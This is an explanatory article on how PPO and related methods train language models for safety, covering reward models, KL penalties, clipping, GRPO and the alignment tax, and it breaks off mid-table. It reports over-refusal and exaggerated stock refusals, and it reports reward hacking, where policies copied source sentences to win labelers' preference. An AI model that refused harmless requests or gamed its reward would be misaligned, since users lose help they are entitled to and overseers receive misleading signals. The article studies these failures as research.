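# Proximal Policy Optimization in safety fine-tuning, and its effect on general ability

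## What is safety fine-tuning, and what might it cost?

Safety fine-tuning is additional training that developers give a language model so that it refuses to help with dangerous acts, produces less toxic text and handles sensitive questions with care. They do this after the model has acquired most of its knowledge and skill. For early chat assistants, the usual algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that limits how much a model changes at each update. Training aimed at one kind of behaviour may also alter others, so a model that learns to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions may become worse at answering history questions. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax.

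In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, a goal that later papers adopted. By "harmless" they meant that it should not be offensive or discriminatory, even through subtext. It should politely refuse to help with dangerous acts, and ideally recognise disguised requests for such help. It should show modesty and care when its advice could have serious consequences. They added that what counts as harmful varies between people and cultures, and depends on who is asking and where. The goals can conflict, most plainly when a user wants help with something that would hurt someone else.

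### Pretraining and example answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words ("learning" often splits into "learn" and "-ing"). Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

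In pretraining, developers start with random parameters and adjust them over an enormous body of text so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Meta trained Llama 3 this way on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). A model gets most of its general knowledge from this stage, and later training might damage that knowledge.

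Predicting a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, which is a reasonable guess at what follows such a line on the internet. The paper also introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, which wrote the story.

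The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them by training on the same next-token objective used in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts for this step. A model that has learned to follow requests, through SFT alone or with further steps, is called an instruction-tuned model. The difference between it and the pretrained model matters a good deal when researchers measure how much general ability a model loses through safety fine-tuning.

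### Preference comparisons and the reward model

Writing good answers is slow and expensive. Comparing answers is easier, so developers also collect preferences. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who must reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer suggests apologising, explaining the delay and naming a new deadline, while the other suggests telling the professor, in effect, to deal with it. A human labeler marks the polite answer as better. For safety training, the pair might be a refusal and a set of working instructions for a weapon.

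From many such pairs developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the polite reply scores 2.0 and the rude one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that labelers will choose the polite reply about 82% of the time. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50%.

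During training, the labeler's choice is known, and the scores are adjusted to make that choice more probable under the formula. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave the labeler's choice. Here it is 0.20 if the labeler chose the polite reply and 1.70 if the labeler chose the rude one, so a confident mistake produces a much stronger correction. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point separately, by shifting the scores until the human-written answers averaged zero.

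The labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Any two labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. A reward model therefore summarizes what a particular group of people, here about 40 contractors, tended to choose under their instructions. Its scores can also reflect the labelers' habits.

### The model as a policy

Once developers have a reward model, they can train the language model by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards. The language model is the policy, the rule that gives a probability to each possible action, and each action is the choice of a token. For each prompt drawn from a list, the policy generates an answer and the reward model scores it. The algorithm then makes the tokens in answers that score higher than expected more probable, and the tokens in answers that score lower than expected less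 probable. No person needs to write or judge answers at this stage. The sequence from human comparisons to the trained policy is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

This loop is not specific to safety, because the comparisons determine what the policy learns. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to put helpfulness first during training, so InstructGPT followed most instructions even when the result could be harmful. When instructed to write toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did. A developer who wants refusals has to include harmful requests among the prompts and reward the model for declining them.

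A policy that chases the reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy that is typically the supervised model from which reinforcement learning began. The quantity to maximise becomes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

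KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence of P from Q is the logarithm of how many times more probable an outcome is under P than under Q, averaged over all outcomes and weighted by their probability under P.

Suppose a model can only refuse or answer a borderline question. The reference model does each half of the time, and after training the policy refuses 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.037, so the shift improves the training objective only if it raises the average reward by more than that. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and is 0.51 when measured from the reference to the policy.

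KL divergence measures every kind of change in a model's output. A model that starts refusing dangerous requests can have the same KL divergence as one that starts getting sums wrong, so researchers need separate tests to find out whether a model has lost anything of value.

### Three costs that are easy to confuse

Safety fine-tuning may reduce a model's knowledge or reasoning ability. Researchers usually check for this by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, before and after training. One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school, university and professional subjects.

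Over-refusal is a different failure, in which a model declines a harmless request that it may be able to answer, often because the request resembles a harmful one. The term "safety tax" can blur this distinction. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) uses it for a gap in refusal rates: across 16 countries, instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. On some of the questions a model refused, its internal probabilities still matched real people's survey answers, so it had kept the knowledge but did not use it to answer. The gap is an imperfect measure of over-refusal because a developer may want some of the refusals on sensitive topics. The refusal rate on benign questions is a better measure. The models also came from many different training recipes, so the result cannot isolate the effect of PPO.

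Refusals can look like lost knowledge on a benchmark. For example, a model may decline a biology question that it could have answered, and the scoring program may mark the refusal as wrong.

Safety fine-tuning may also make the writing worse. Answers can become short, evasive or repetitive, or different prompts can get the same stock reply. In the InstructGPT experiments, the supervised model was the least toxic of those tested, but labelers also liked its text least and found that it continued the prompts poorly. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that its answers were very short or degenerate. An automatic toxicity score would not detect this problem, because a model that writes almost nothing produces little toxic text. They also noticed that the PPO-trained model hedged. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it began by explaining that nobody could accurately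 predict the result. They attributed the hedging partly to their instructions that labelers reward humility.

One common measure of fluency is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, but on existing text it measures how well a model predicts, so a model could score well and still give every user much the same answer.

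### The alignment tax

The idea of an alignment tax is older than chat assistants. *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, an online essay, traces it to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits the researcher Paul Christiano with popularizing the term. In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) used it for everything given up by insisting on systems that share human aims, which can include developers' time and computing power as well as performance.

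Askell and colleagues extended the question to large language models and used test scores to study it, describing a general concern that "aligned models may be weaker than raw or unaligned models". They tested a mild intervention, placing fourteen example conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each problem, and in some runs training the model to behave as if the conversations were there. With the conversations included, small models got worse at writing Python code, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved. On Lambada, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse. Neither procedure was reinforcement learning, and they warned that stronger interventions might cause larger losses.

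The size of the tax matters mostly because of the incentives it creates. Jan Leike, who helped to lead the InstructGPT project, makes this argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Suppose several companies have equally capable pretrained models and one of them gives up some coding ability for safety. Customers who care about coding can easily switch to a less careful competitor, since they use the models over the internet. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market. Even without competitors, a company has an incentive to keep the tax low, because a weaker product is worth less to its buyers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes complexity of implementation in the tax, alongside lost ability, and expects developers to adopt techniques for which both are low.

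For the rest of the subject the narrow, measurable sense is the useful one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as a subtraction:

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

A positive tax is a loss and a negative tax is a gain. The size of the tax depends on the test. After Sun and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on safety data, its MMLU score fell from 71.07 to 70.00, a tax of about 1 point. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, fell from 67.28 to 57.12, a tax of about 10 points.

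The measured tax depends just as much on which model counts as "before". The paper's formula starts from the pretrained model, but its experiments start from the instruction-tuned one. Suppose the pretrained Llama had scored 40 on IFEval (an invented figure). The safety-trained model's score of 57.12 would then give a tax of about −17, a large gain. Both subtractions are correct, but the one that starts from the pretrained model combines the effects of instruction tuning and safety training, so a large gain from instruction tuning can hide a real loss from safety training.

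Comparing a safety-tuned model with the pretrained model can also overstate the loss caused by safety tuning, if instruction tuning had already lowered the score. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT's benchmark results with those of the pretrained GPT-3, so their alignment tax includes the effects of both the supervised stage and PPO.

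## How does PPO limit how far a model changes?

PPO can reduce a model's abilities only by changing its token probabilities, so the size of those changes matters. RLHF normally limits them in two ways. Clipping, which is part of PPO itself, discourages large changes within one round of updates. The KL penalty discourages drift from a fixed reference model throughout training. Clipping began as a fix that needed little computation for a weakness in an older method, the policy gradient.

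### From the policy gradient to trust regions

The policy gradient is the basic way to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable. The choice of each token a depends on the state s, which is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The algorithm takes a step that increases the average, over the sampled tokens, of

log π(a | s) × A(s, a)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the token and A is the token's advantage:

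A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average reward from this point on, before the policy picks a token. Q(s, a) is the average reward if it picks token a and then continues as usual. Suppose answers to a request for a bomb recipe average a reward of 0.2, while those that begin with "Sorry" average 0.7. The advantage of "Sorry" is the difference, 0.5, so the update makes it more likely. A token with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

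These estimates describe the policy that generated the answers, so they become less reliable once the parameters change and the policy writes different text. But generating answers takes a lot of computation, and developers would like to take several steps on each batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reported that doing this with the plain objective often led to "destructively large policy updates".

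Two years earlier, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, had worked out how large a step is safe. Their method, TRPO, uses the old batch to predict how well a changed policy would perform, and they proved a limit on how wrong the prediction can be:

real performance ≥ predicted performance − C × (largest KL divergence between old and new policy in any state)

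C = 4mγ / (1 − γ)²

Here m is the size of the largest advantage, and γ is a discount factor, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If the policy doesn't change, the right-hand side equals current performance, so any step that raises the right-hand side must also raise real performance.

This guarantee allows only tiny steps. If m is 1 and γ is 0.99, then C is 39,600, so a divergence of 0.001 subtracts almost 40 from the predicted performance. In practice, TRPO drops the penalty and maximises predicted performance while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a chosen threshold. The policies within that threshold form the "trust region".

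The original formula usually gives no useful guarantee for language models, because developers usually do not discount later rewards, which means setting γ to 1, and this makes C infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a replacement whose penalty grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. The replacement measures change by total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. For answers of 500 tokens and rewards no larger than 1, moving 0.1% of the probability at every token subtracts about 0.5 from the guaranteed reward. The theory supports small steps, but it does not show that the step sizes used in practice are safe.

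### The clipped objective

TRPO is also costly to run, because enforcing the threshold requires information about the curvature of the KL divergence as well as the slope of the objective. PPO replaces the threshold with a change to the objective, so that ordinary gradient steps suffice. For each sampled token, it compares the model being updated with the copy that generated the batch:

ratio = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

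The ratio starts at 1, and a value of 1.5 means that the token has become 50% more probable. PPO then maximises the average, over all tokens in the batch, of

min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The term ratio × A keeps growing as a token with a positive advantage becomes more probable. The clip function holds the ratio within a fixed range, from 0.8 to 1.2 at the 2017 paper's suggested ε of 0.2. The objective uses the smaller of ratio × A and clipped ratio × A, so moving the ratio beyond the range never raises the objective, but moving it in the wrong direction still lowers it.

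Consider a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated the batch:

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio × A | Clipped ratio × A | Smaller term | Effect on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | raises the probability further |
| +1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| +1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | raises it back |
| −1 | 0.09 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | lowers the probability further |
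| −1 | 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 0.15 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | lowers it back |

The incentive to raise the probability ends at 0.12 when the advantage is positive, and the incentive to lower it ends at 0.08 when the advantage is negative.

To estimate the advantages, PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict V(s) from the prompt and the partial answer. Training reduces the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed. The algorithm then calculates how far each token changed the outlook:

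δ = reward at this token + γ × V(next state) − V(this state)

The reward model scores only the finished answer, so in the middle of an answer δ is mostly the change in the value model's prediction. The advantage adds up δ for the current token and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ at each step. Suppose the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.7 when the policy writes "Sorry", the finished answer scores 0.9, and γ is 1. If λ is 0, the advantage of "Sorry" is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, which relies entirely on the value model. If λ is 1, it is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which relies on how this one answer ended. Developers choose a λ in between to balance the value model's errors against the chance variation in how a single answer ends.

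In each round, PPO makes several passes over a batch of scored answers, updating both networks. The updated policy then generates the next batch and serves as the "old" policy for the next round.

Schulman and colleagues tested the objective in 2017 on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at ε = 0.2, PPO averaged 0.82. With no clipping or penalty, it averaged −0.39, largely because it did far worse than a random policy on one task. Replacing clipping with a KL penalty gave 0.74 at best. These policies had only two hidden layers of 64 units each, much smaller than language models, so the results are weak evidence about how PPO affects language models.

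Clipping limits the change only relative to the model that produced the current batch, so it can slow a model's drift but doesn't limit the total. If the token's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12 in one round, the next round starts from 0.12 and the incentive to raise it ends at 0.144. Ten such rounds could in principle take the probability to about 0.62 (0.10 × 1.2¹⁰). Training runs last much longer. In one of the first applications of PPO to language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained on 2 million answers in batches of 1,024 for their style tasks, or almost 2,000 rounds.

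### The KL penalty against a fixed reference

To limit the total distance, Ziegler and colleagues measured every change from the model that they started with. For each answer, PPO received the reward

R = reward model score − β × log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) )

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence from the reference model. If an answer is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference, the logarithm is 2.3, and the penalty is 0.23 when β is 0.1. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum over tokens, and software can apply the penalty token by token. The 2017 PPO paper also tried KL penalties, but it measured them from the policy that generated the latest batch, so the baseline resets with each batch, as it does with clipping.

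Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, where labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues more generally that, without a penalty, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. It cites earlier work on translation, summarisation and dialogue in which maximising reward had made text less fluent and more repetitive.

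With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula. For one prompt, the task is to choose probabilities π(y) for all possible answers y so as to maximise

Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β × log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

where r(y) is the reward model's score. The solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z = Σ π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

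r(y) = β × log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β × log Z

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same derivation for AI agents. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reaches the result with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for maximising under a constraint. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

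For example, a reference model might comply with a harmful request 90% of the time and refuse 10% of the time, while the reward model gives −1 for compliance and +1 for refusal. With β at 1, compliance gets a weight of 0.9 × exp(−1) = 0.331 and refusal gets 0.1 × exp(1) = 0.272, so the refusal rate is 0.272 / (0.331 + 0.272), or about 45%. With β at 0.5, the weights are 0.122 and 0.739, and the refusal rate rises to about 86%. With β at 0.1, the policy refuses practically every time.

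The reference model matters as much as β. In this example, a β of 0.5 multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(4), about 55. If the reference refused once in 10,000 attempts, the optimal policy would refuse only about 0.5% of the time. This gives developers a reason to teach some refusals by supervised fine-tuning first and use that model as the reference.

The formula also implies that, ideally, safety training need not reduce abilities outside safety. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so if a safety reward gives every answer to a history question the same score, the optimal policy answers that question exactly as the reference does. Real training falls short of this ideal because a network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a step that changes its answer to one prompt can change its answers to others. PPO may also stop well before the optimum. With a small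 model and a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that the policy was still significantly short of the optimum after 2 million answers, and that longer training closed most of the gap.

### Why cautious updates appeal in safety work

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. In summarisation experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, for example, models trained without a supervised stage copied whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in their summaries of news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The researchers suspected that labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. In safety training, a similar shortcut would be to reward anything that looks like a refusal.

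Limiting drift makes it harder for the policy to exploit such errors, but it cannot correct them. Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty in these runs, and the models still became copiers. This happened because the optimum balances the reward for a change against its size, regardless of whether the change is desirable. If the reward model gave +1 for refusing a harmless chemistry question and −1 for answering it, a β of 0.5 would raise refusals from 10% to 86% there too.

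Another reason for caution is that safety prompts cover only a narrow part of what people ask. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of about 44,600 prompts in 19 categories of harm, such as cybercrime, human trafficking and animal abuse. Training on such prompts does not reward a model for staying able to do algebra, so developers may hope to protect that ability by keeping all changes small. This protection is indirect because the KL penalty covers only answers to the training prompts. If those are all harmful requests, the penalty does not measure changes in how the model does algebra.

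A bad update can also be hard to undo. PPO learns from answers that the policy has just produced. If one update makes the policy refuse everything, the next batch contains only refusals, and the algorithm has no helpful answers to reinforce. Developers can go back to a saved copy of the model, but only if they notice the damage. They may not notice it from the reward, which doesn't fall when the model loses a skill that no training prompt uses.

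Qi and colleagues found that a few updates can cause most of the harm. They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable algorithm should have approached a perfect score. Without a trust region, performance eventually collapsed, even at very low learning rates. Training became stable when they blocked only the updates that lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more after a bad answer, which made up at most 0.5% of all updates. They suggested that strongly penalising a high-probability token can corrupt the model's internal knowledge.

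Safety training has to do something similar to that. A model that readily complies with harmful requests gives a high probability to the opening words of a compliant answer, and training must lower that probability. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiment rewarded correct mathematics. Part of the instability also arose because the program that generated the answers and the program that updated the model computed slightly different probabilities from the same parameters.

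Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* that the penalty for moving away from the reference model conflicts with the safety objective, because it pulls the policy back towards an unsafe model. They removed the penalty from their algorithm and restricted the direction of updates instead. In the worked example, the optimal policy with β at 1 still complies with the harmful request 55% of the time, which supports their objection. The objection is weaker when the reference model has already learned to refuse, because the penalty then preserves less unsafe behaviour.

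### How tightly the limits hold

Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's ratio past a set limit, but it doesn't stop the ratio from going past it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) that every ratio equals 1 at the start of a round, so the first step is the same as it would be without clipping. A large first step can move a ratio well past the limit. The clipped term then does nothing to bring it back, and steps that respond to other tokens can push it further. When they trained simulated robots with PPO, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit. The average KL divergence between successive policies still stayed small in well-tuned runs, so the overall change per round was better controlled than the individual ratios.

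Engstrom and colleagues also tested how much clipping contributes to PPO's success. The standard software added nine techniques that the 2017 paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. On a walking task, PPO scored 3,292 with these additions and 2,735 without them. TRPO scored 3,050 with similar additions and 2,791 without them. A version of PPO without clipping, but with carefully chosen additions, scored 2,867 on that task and did about as well as standard PPO on two others.

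This seems to contradict the 2017 result, in which removing clipping was disastrous. The learning rate probably explains the difference. The 2017 comparison kept it fixed, whereas Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best value for each version. Without clipping, the best learning rates were about an eighth to a fifth of those for standard PPO. Smaller steps can apparently have much of the same effect as clipping, at least on simulated robots. Studies that report using PPO may therefore differ considerably in how much they limited the model's change. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tracking the KL divergence during training even with clipping, because clipping can fail to prevent a destructive change.

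A further difficulty with language models is that PPO restrains small changes to rare tokens, which make up most of the vocabulary, but allows large changes to the few very probable ones. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, far beyond the clipping range, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. In their second example, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is about 0.81, which is within the range, although 19% of the probability has moved.

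Clipping could strongly affect how a model learns to refuse. Suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 99% of the time and with "Sorry" 0.01% of the time. If each round moved the probabilities exactly to the clipping limit, "Sure" would fall below 50% after four rounds, while "Sorry" would need 47 rounds to rise above 50%. Meanwhile, the probability taken from "Sure" would have to go to other tokens. Clipping acts only on tokens that appear in the batch, so it would not limit how much an opening grew if the policy had not sampled it.

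Researchers have proposed several alternatives to PPO's standard clipping. Qi and colleagues block updates based on how much probability has moved, and their method trained faster and more stably than GRPO, a relative of PPO, in most of their tests. *TROLL* (2025) replaces clipping with a projection that returns the policy to the trust region. *BandPO* (2026) keeps clipping but varies the width of the allowed range with the token's probability. Most of this work aims to improve reasoning scores, and higher reward in training does not show that a method preserves other abilities.

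The KL penalty has implementation problems of its own. Nobody can compute the exact divergence, because it is a sum over every possible answer, so software estimates it from the sampled ones. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimates. For each token, let q be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. The estimates are

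K1 = −log q

K3 = q − 1 − log q

If the policy has doubled a token's probability, q is 0.5, K1 is 0.69 and K3 is 0.19. If it has halved the probability, q is 2, K1 is −0.69 and K3 is 0.31. K3 is never negative and varies less from sample to sample than K1. Both give the correct divergence when averaged over enough samples from the current policy.

These estimates can still push the model in the wrong direction, depending on whether the software puts them in the reward or the loss. PPO in RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward, and with K1 this produces the correct push on average. If the software adds K1 directly to the loss, the average push is exactly zero, so the penalty only adds noise. Shah and colleagues tested K1 and K3 in both positions while training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics. K1 in the loss made some runs unstable, and K3 in the reward led to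 collapse. K3 in the loss was stable, although its push was biased. K1 in the reward gave better results, both on mathematics and on college science questions outside the training task. They used a simpler algorithm than PPO, but the arithmetic of the estimates is the same. Readers therefore can't learn much about a penalty's strength from a reported β unless the paper also states which estimate was used and where it was applied.

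### What GRPO keeps and drops

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's probability ratio, clipping and KL penalty against a reference model. It drops the value model, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says this reduces the number of large networks from three to two, the policy and the reference. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss, usually estimated with K3, a combination that is biased but stable.

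In place of a value model, GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model answers a harmful request four times. Three answers comply and score −1, and one refuses and scores +1. The average score is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the refusal gets an advantage of 1.73 and each compliant answer gets −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, whereas a value model can give more credit to the token at which the answer turned into a refusal.

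If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the KL term changes the model in that case. This affects safety training when refusals are very rare or nearly universal. With a refusal rate of 1% and eight answers per prompt, about 92% of groups would contain no refusal, and the model would learn nothing about refusing from them.

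A learned reward model seldom gives exact ties, but small differences between its scores can cause the opposite problem. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 produce the same advantages as −1, −1, −1 and +1. A trivial difference, perhaps an error in the reward model, can then cause as large an update as the difference between a refusal and bomb-making instructions.

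## How is PPO used to make a language model safer?

InstructGPT is a convenient example of the PPO training loop because Ouyang and colleagues published nearly all of their settings. Their labelers prioritized helpfulness, but safety training uses much the same loop with different prompts and rewards.

### One training round

A round of PPO uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Training updates only the policy and the value model.

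In the largest InstructGPT run, the policy and the reference model had 175 billion parameters each, while the reward and value models had only 6 billion each. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, and using reward and value models of that size would have made PPO require far more compute. The value model began as a copy of the reward model.

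Each round then goes as follows:

1. The software draws 512 prompts from about 31,000 that OpenAI's customers had submitted.
2. The policy writes one answer to each prompt, sampling every token at exactly the probability that it gives that token.
3. The reward model scores each finished answer.
4. The software compares each token's probability under the policy and the reference, and subtracts the KL penalty, with β at 0.02.
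5. The value model's predictions turn these rewards into an advantage for every token.
6. The software splits the answers into eight groups of 64 and takes one gradient step on each group, with a clip range of 0.2.

Ouyang and colleagues trained their models on 256,000 answers, over 500 rounds and 4,000 gradient steps. Each prompt appeared about eight times, with a new answer each time. The main InstructGPT models also trained on pretraining text at every step, to preserve their earlier abilities.

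Suppose one of the prompts asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the policy refuses, and the reward model gives the refusal a score of 1.2. If the refusal's log-probability is 5 higher under the policy than under the reference, the penalty is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 and the net reward is 1.1. If the value model predicted 0.3 from the prompt alone, and λ is 1, the first token of the refusal gets an advantage of 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, so the update makes that token more probable.

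These settings restrain the policy only loosely. With β at 0.02, one extra point of reward offsets the penalty for a KL divergence of 50. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point advantage raises the probability that an answer is preferred from 50% to 73%. Clipping also has little effect, because the software uses each answer for a single step, and before that step only steps on other answers can change its probability ratio.

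### One reward model for both aims

The simplest way to bring safety into the reward is to train one reward model on comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For the helpfulness comparisons, crowdworkers asked the model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better of two answers. For the harmlessness comparisons, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful answer.

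For the wifi request, a worker might see one answer with instructions and another that says "I can't answer that". The worker marks the instructions as more harmful, so the reward model learns to score the refusal higher. For a harmless request, such as a recipe for the toffee called Christmas Crack, a worker marks the more helpful answer, and the reward model learns to score that one higher. The same network produces both scores, so it has to use the prompt to determine which standard applies. Bai and colleagues found that this works only if the training data include both kinds of comparison. Reward models trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because the most helpful answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful one.

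PPO then trained the policy on about 137,000 prompts from the comparison data and 369,000 written by a language model. The KL coefficient was only 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually below 0.1. Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to harmlessness being easier to learn than helpfulness. A policy can score well on a harmful prompt just by recognising it and declining, but a helpful answer takes skill. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores could still rise.

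The labeling procedure made the problem worse because workers picked the more harmful answer at every turn, so the data showed what to avoid but seldom showed a good reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan. They used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during PPO as a partial remedy, and expected that asking workers to choose the best answer instead of the worst would fix the problem more fully.

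### Two reward models and a rule

In *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023), Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because it thought the conflict between the two aims might confuse a single model. The benefit was clearer for helpfulness than for safety. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with labelers 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with labelers 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. That gap widened to 94.3% against 89.9% on pairs in which labelers had called one answer significantly better.

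Labelers wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and chose the safer of two answers. In 18% of these pairs only the chosen answer was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. When both were unsafe, the reward model could learn only which answer was less unsafe.

PPO needs a single number, so Touvron and colleagues combined the two scores, each between 0 and 1, with a rule:

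score = safety score, if the prompt carries a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15

score = helpfulness score, otherwise

The tag marks prompts that might draw out unsafe answers. The software then converts the score s to log(s / (1 − s)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 1, and rescales the results so that they balance properly against the KL penalty. With invented scores, and before the rescaling, the two example prompts work out like this:

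| Prompt | Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score used | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wifi (tagged) | gives instructions | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.03 | −3.5 |
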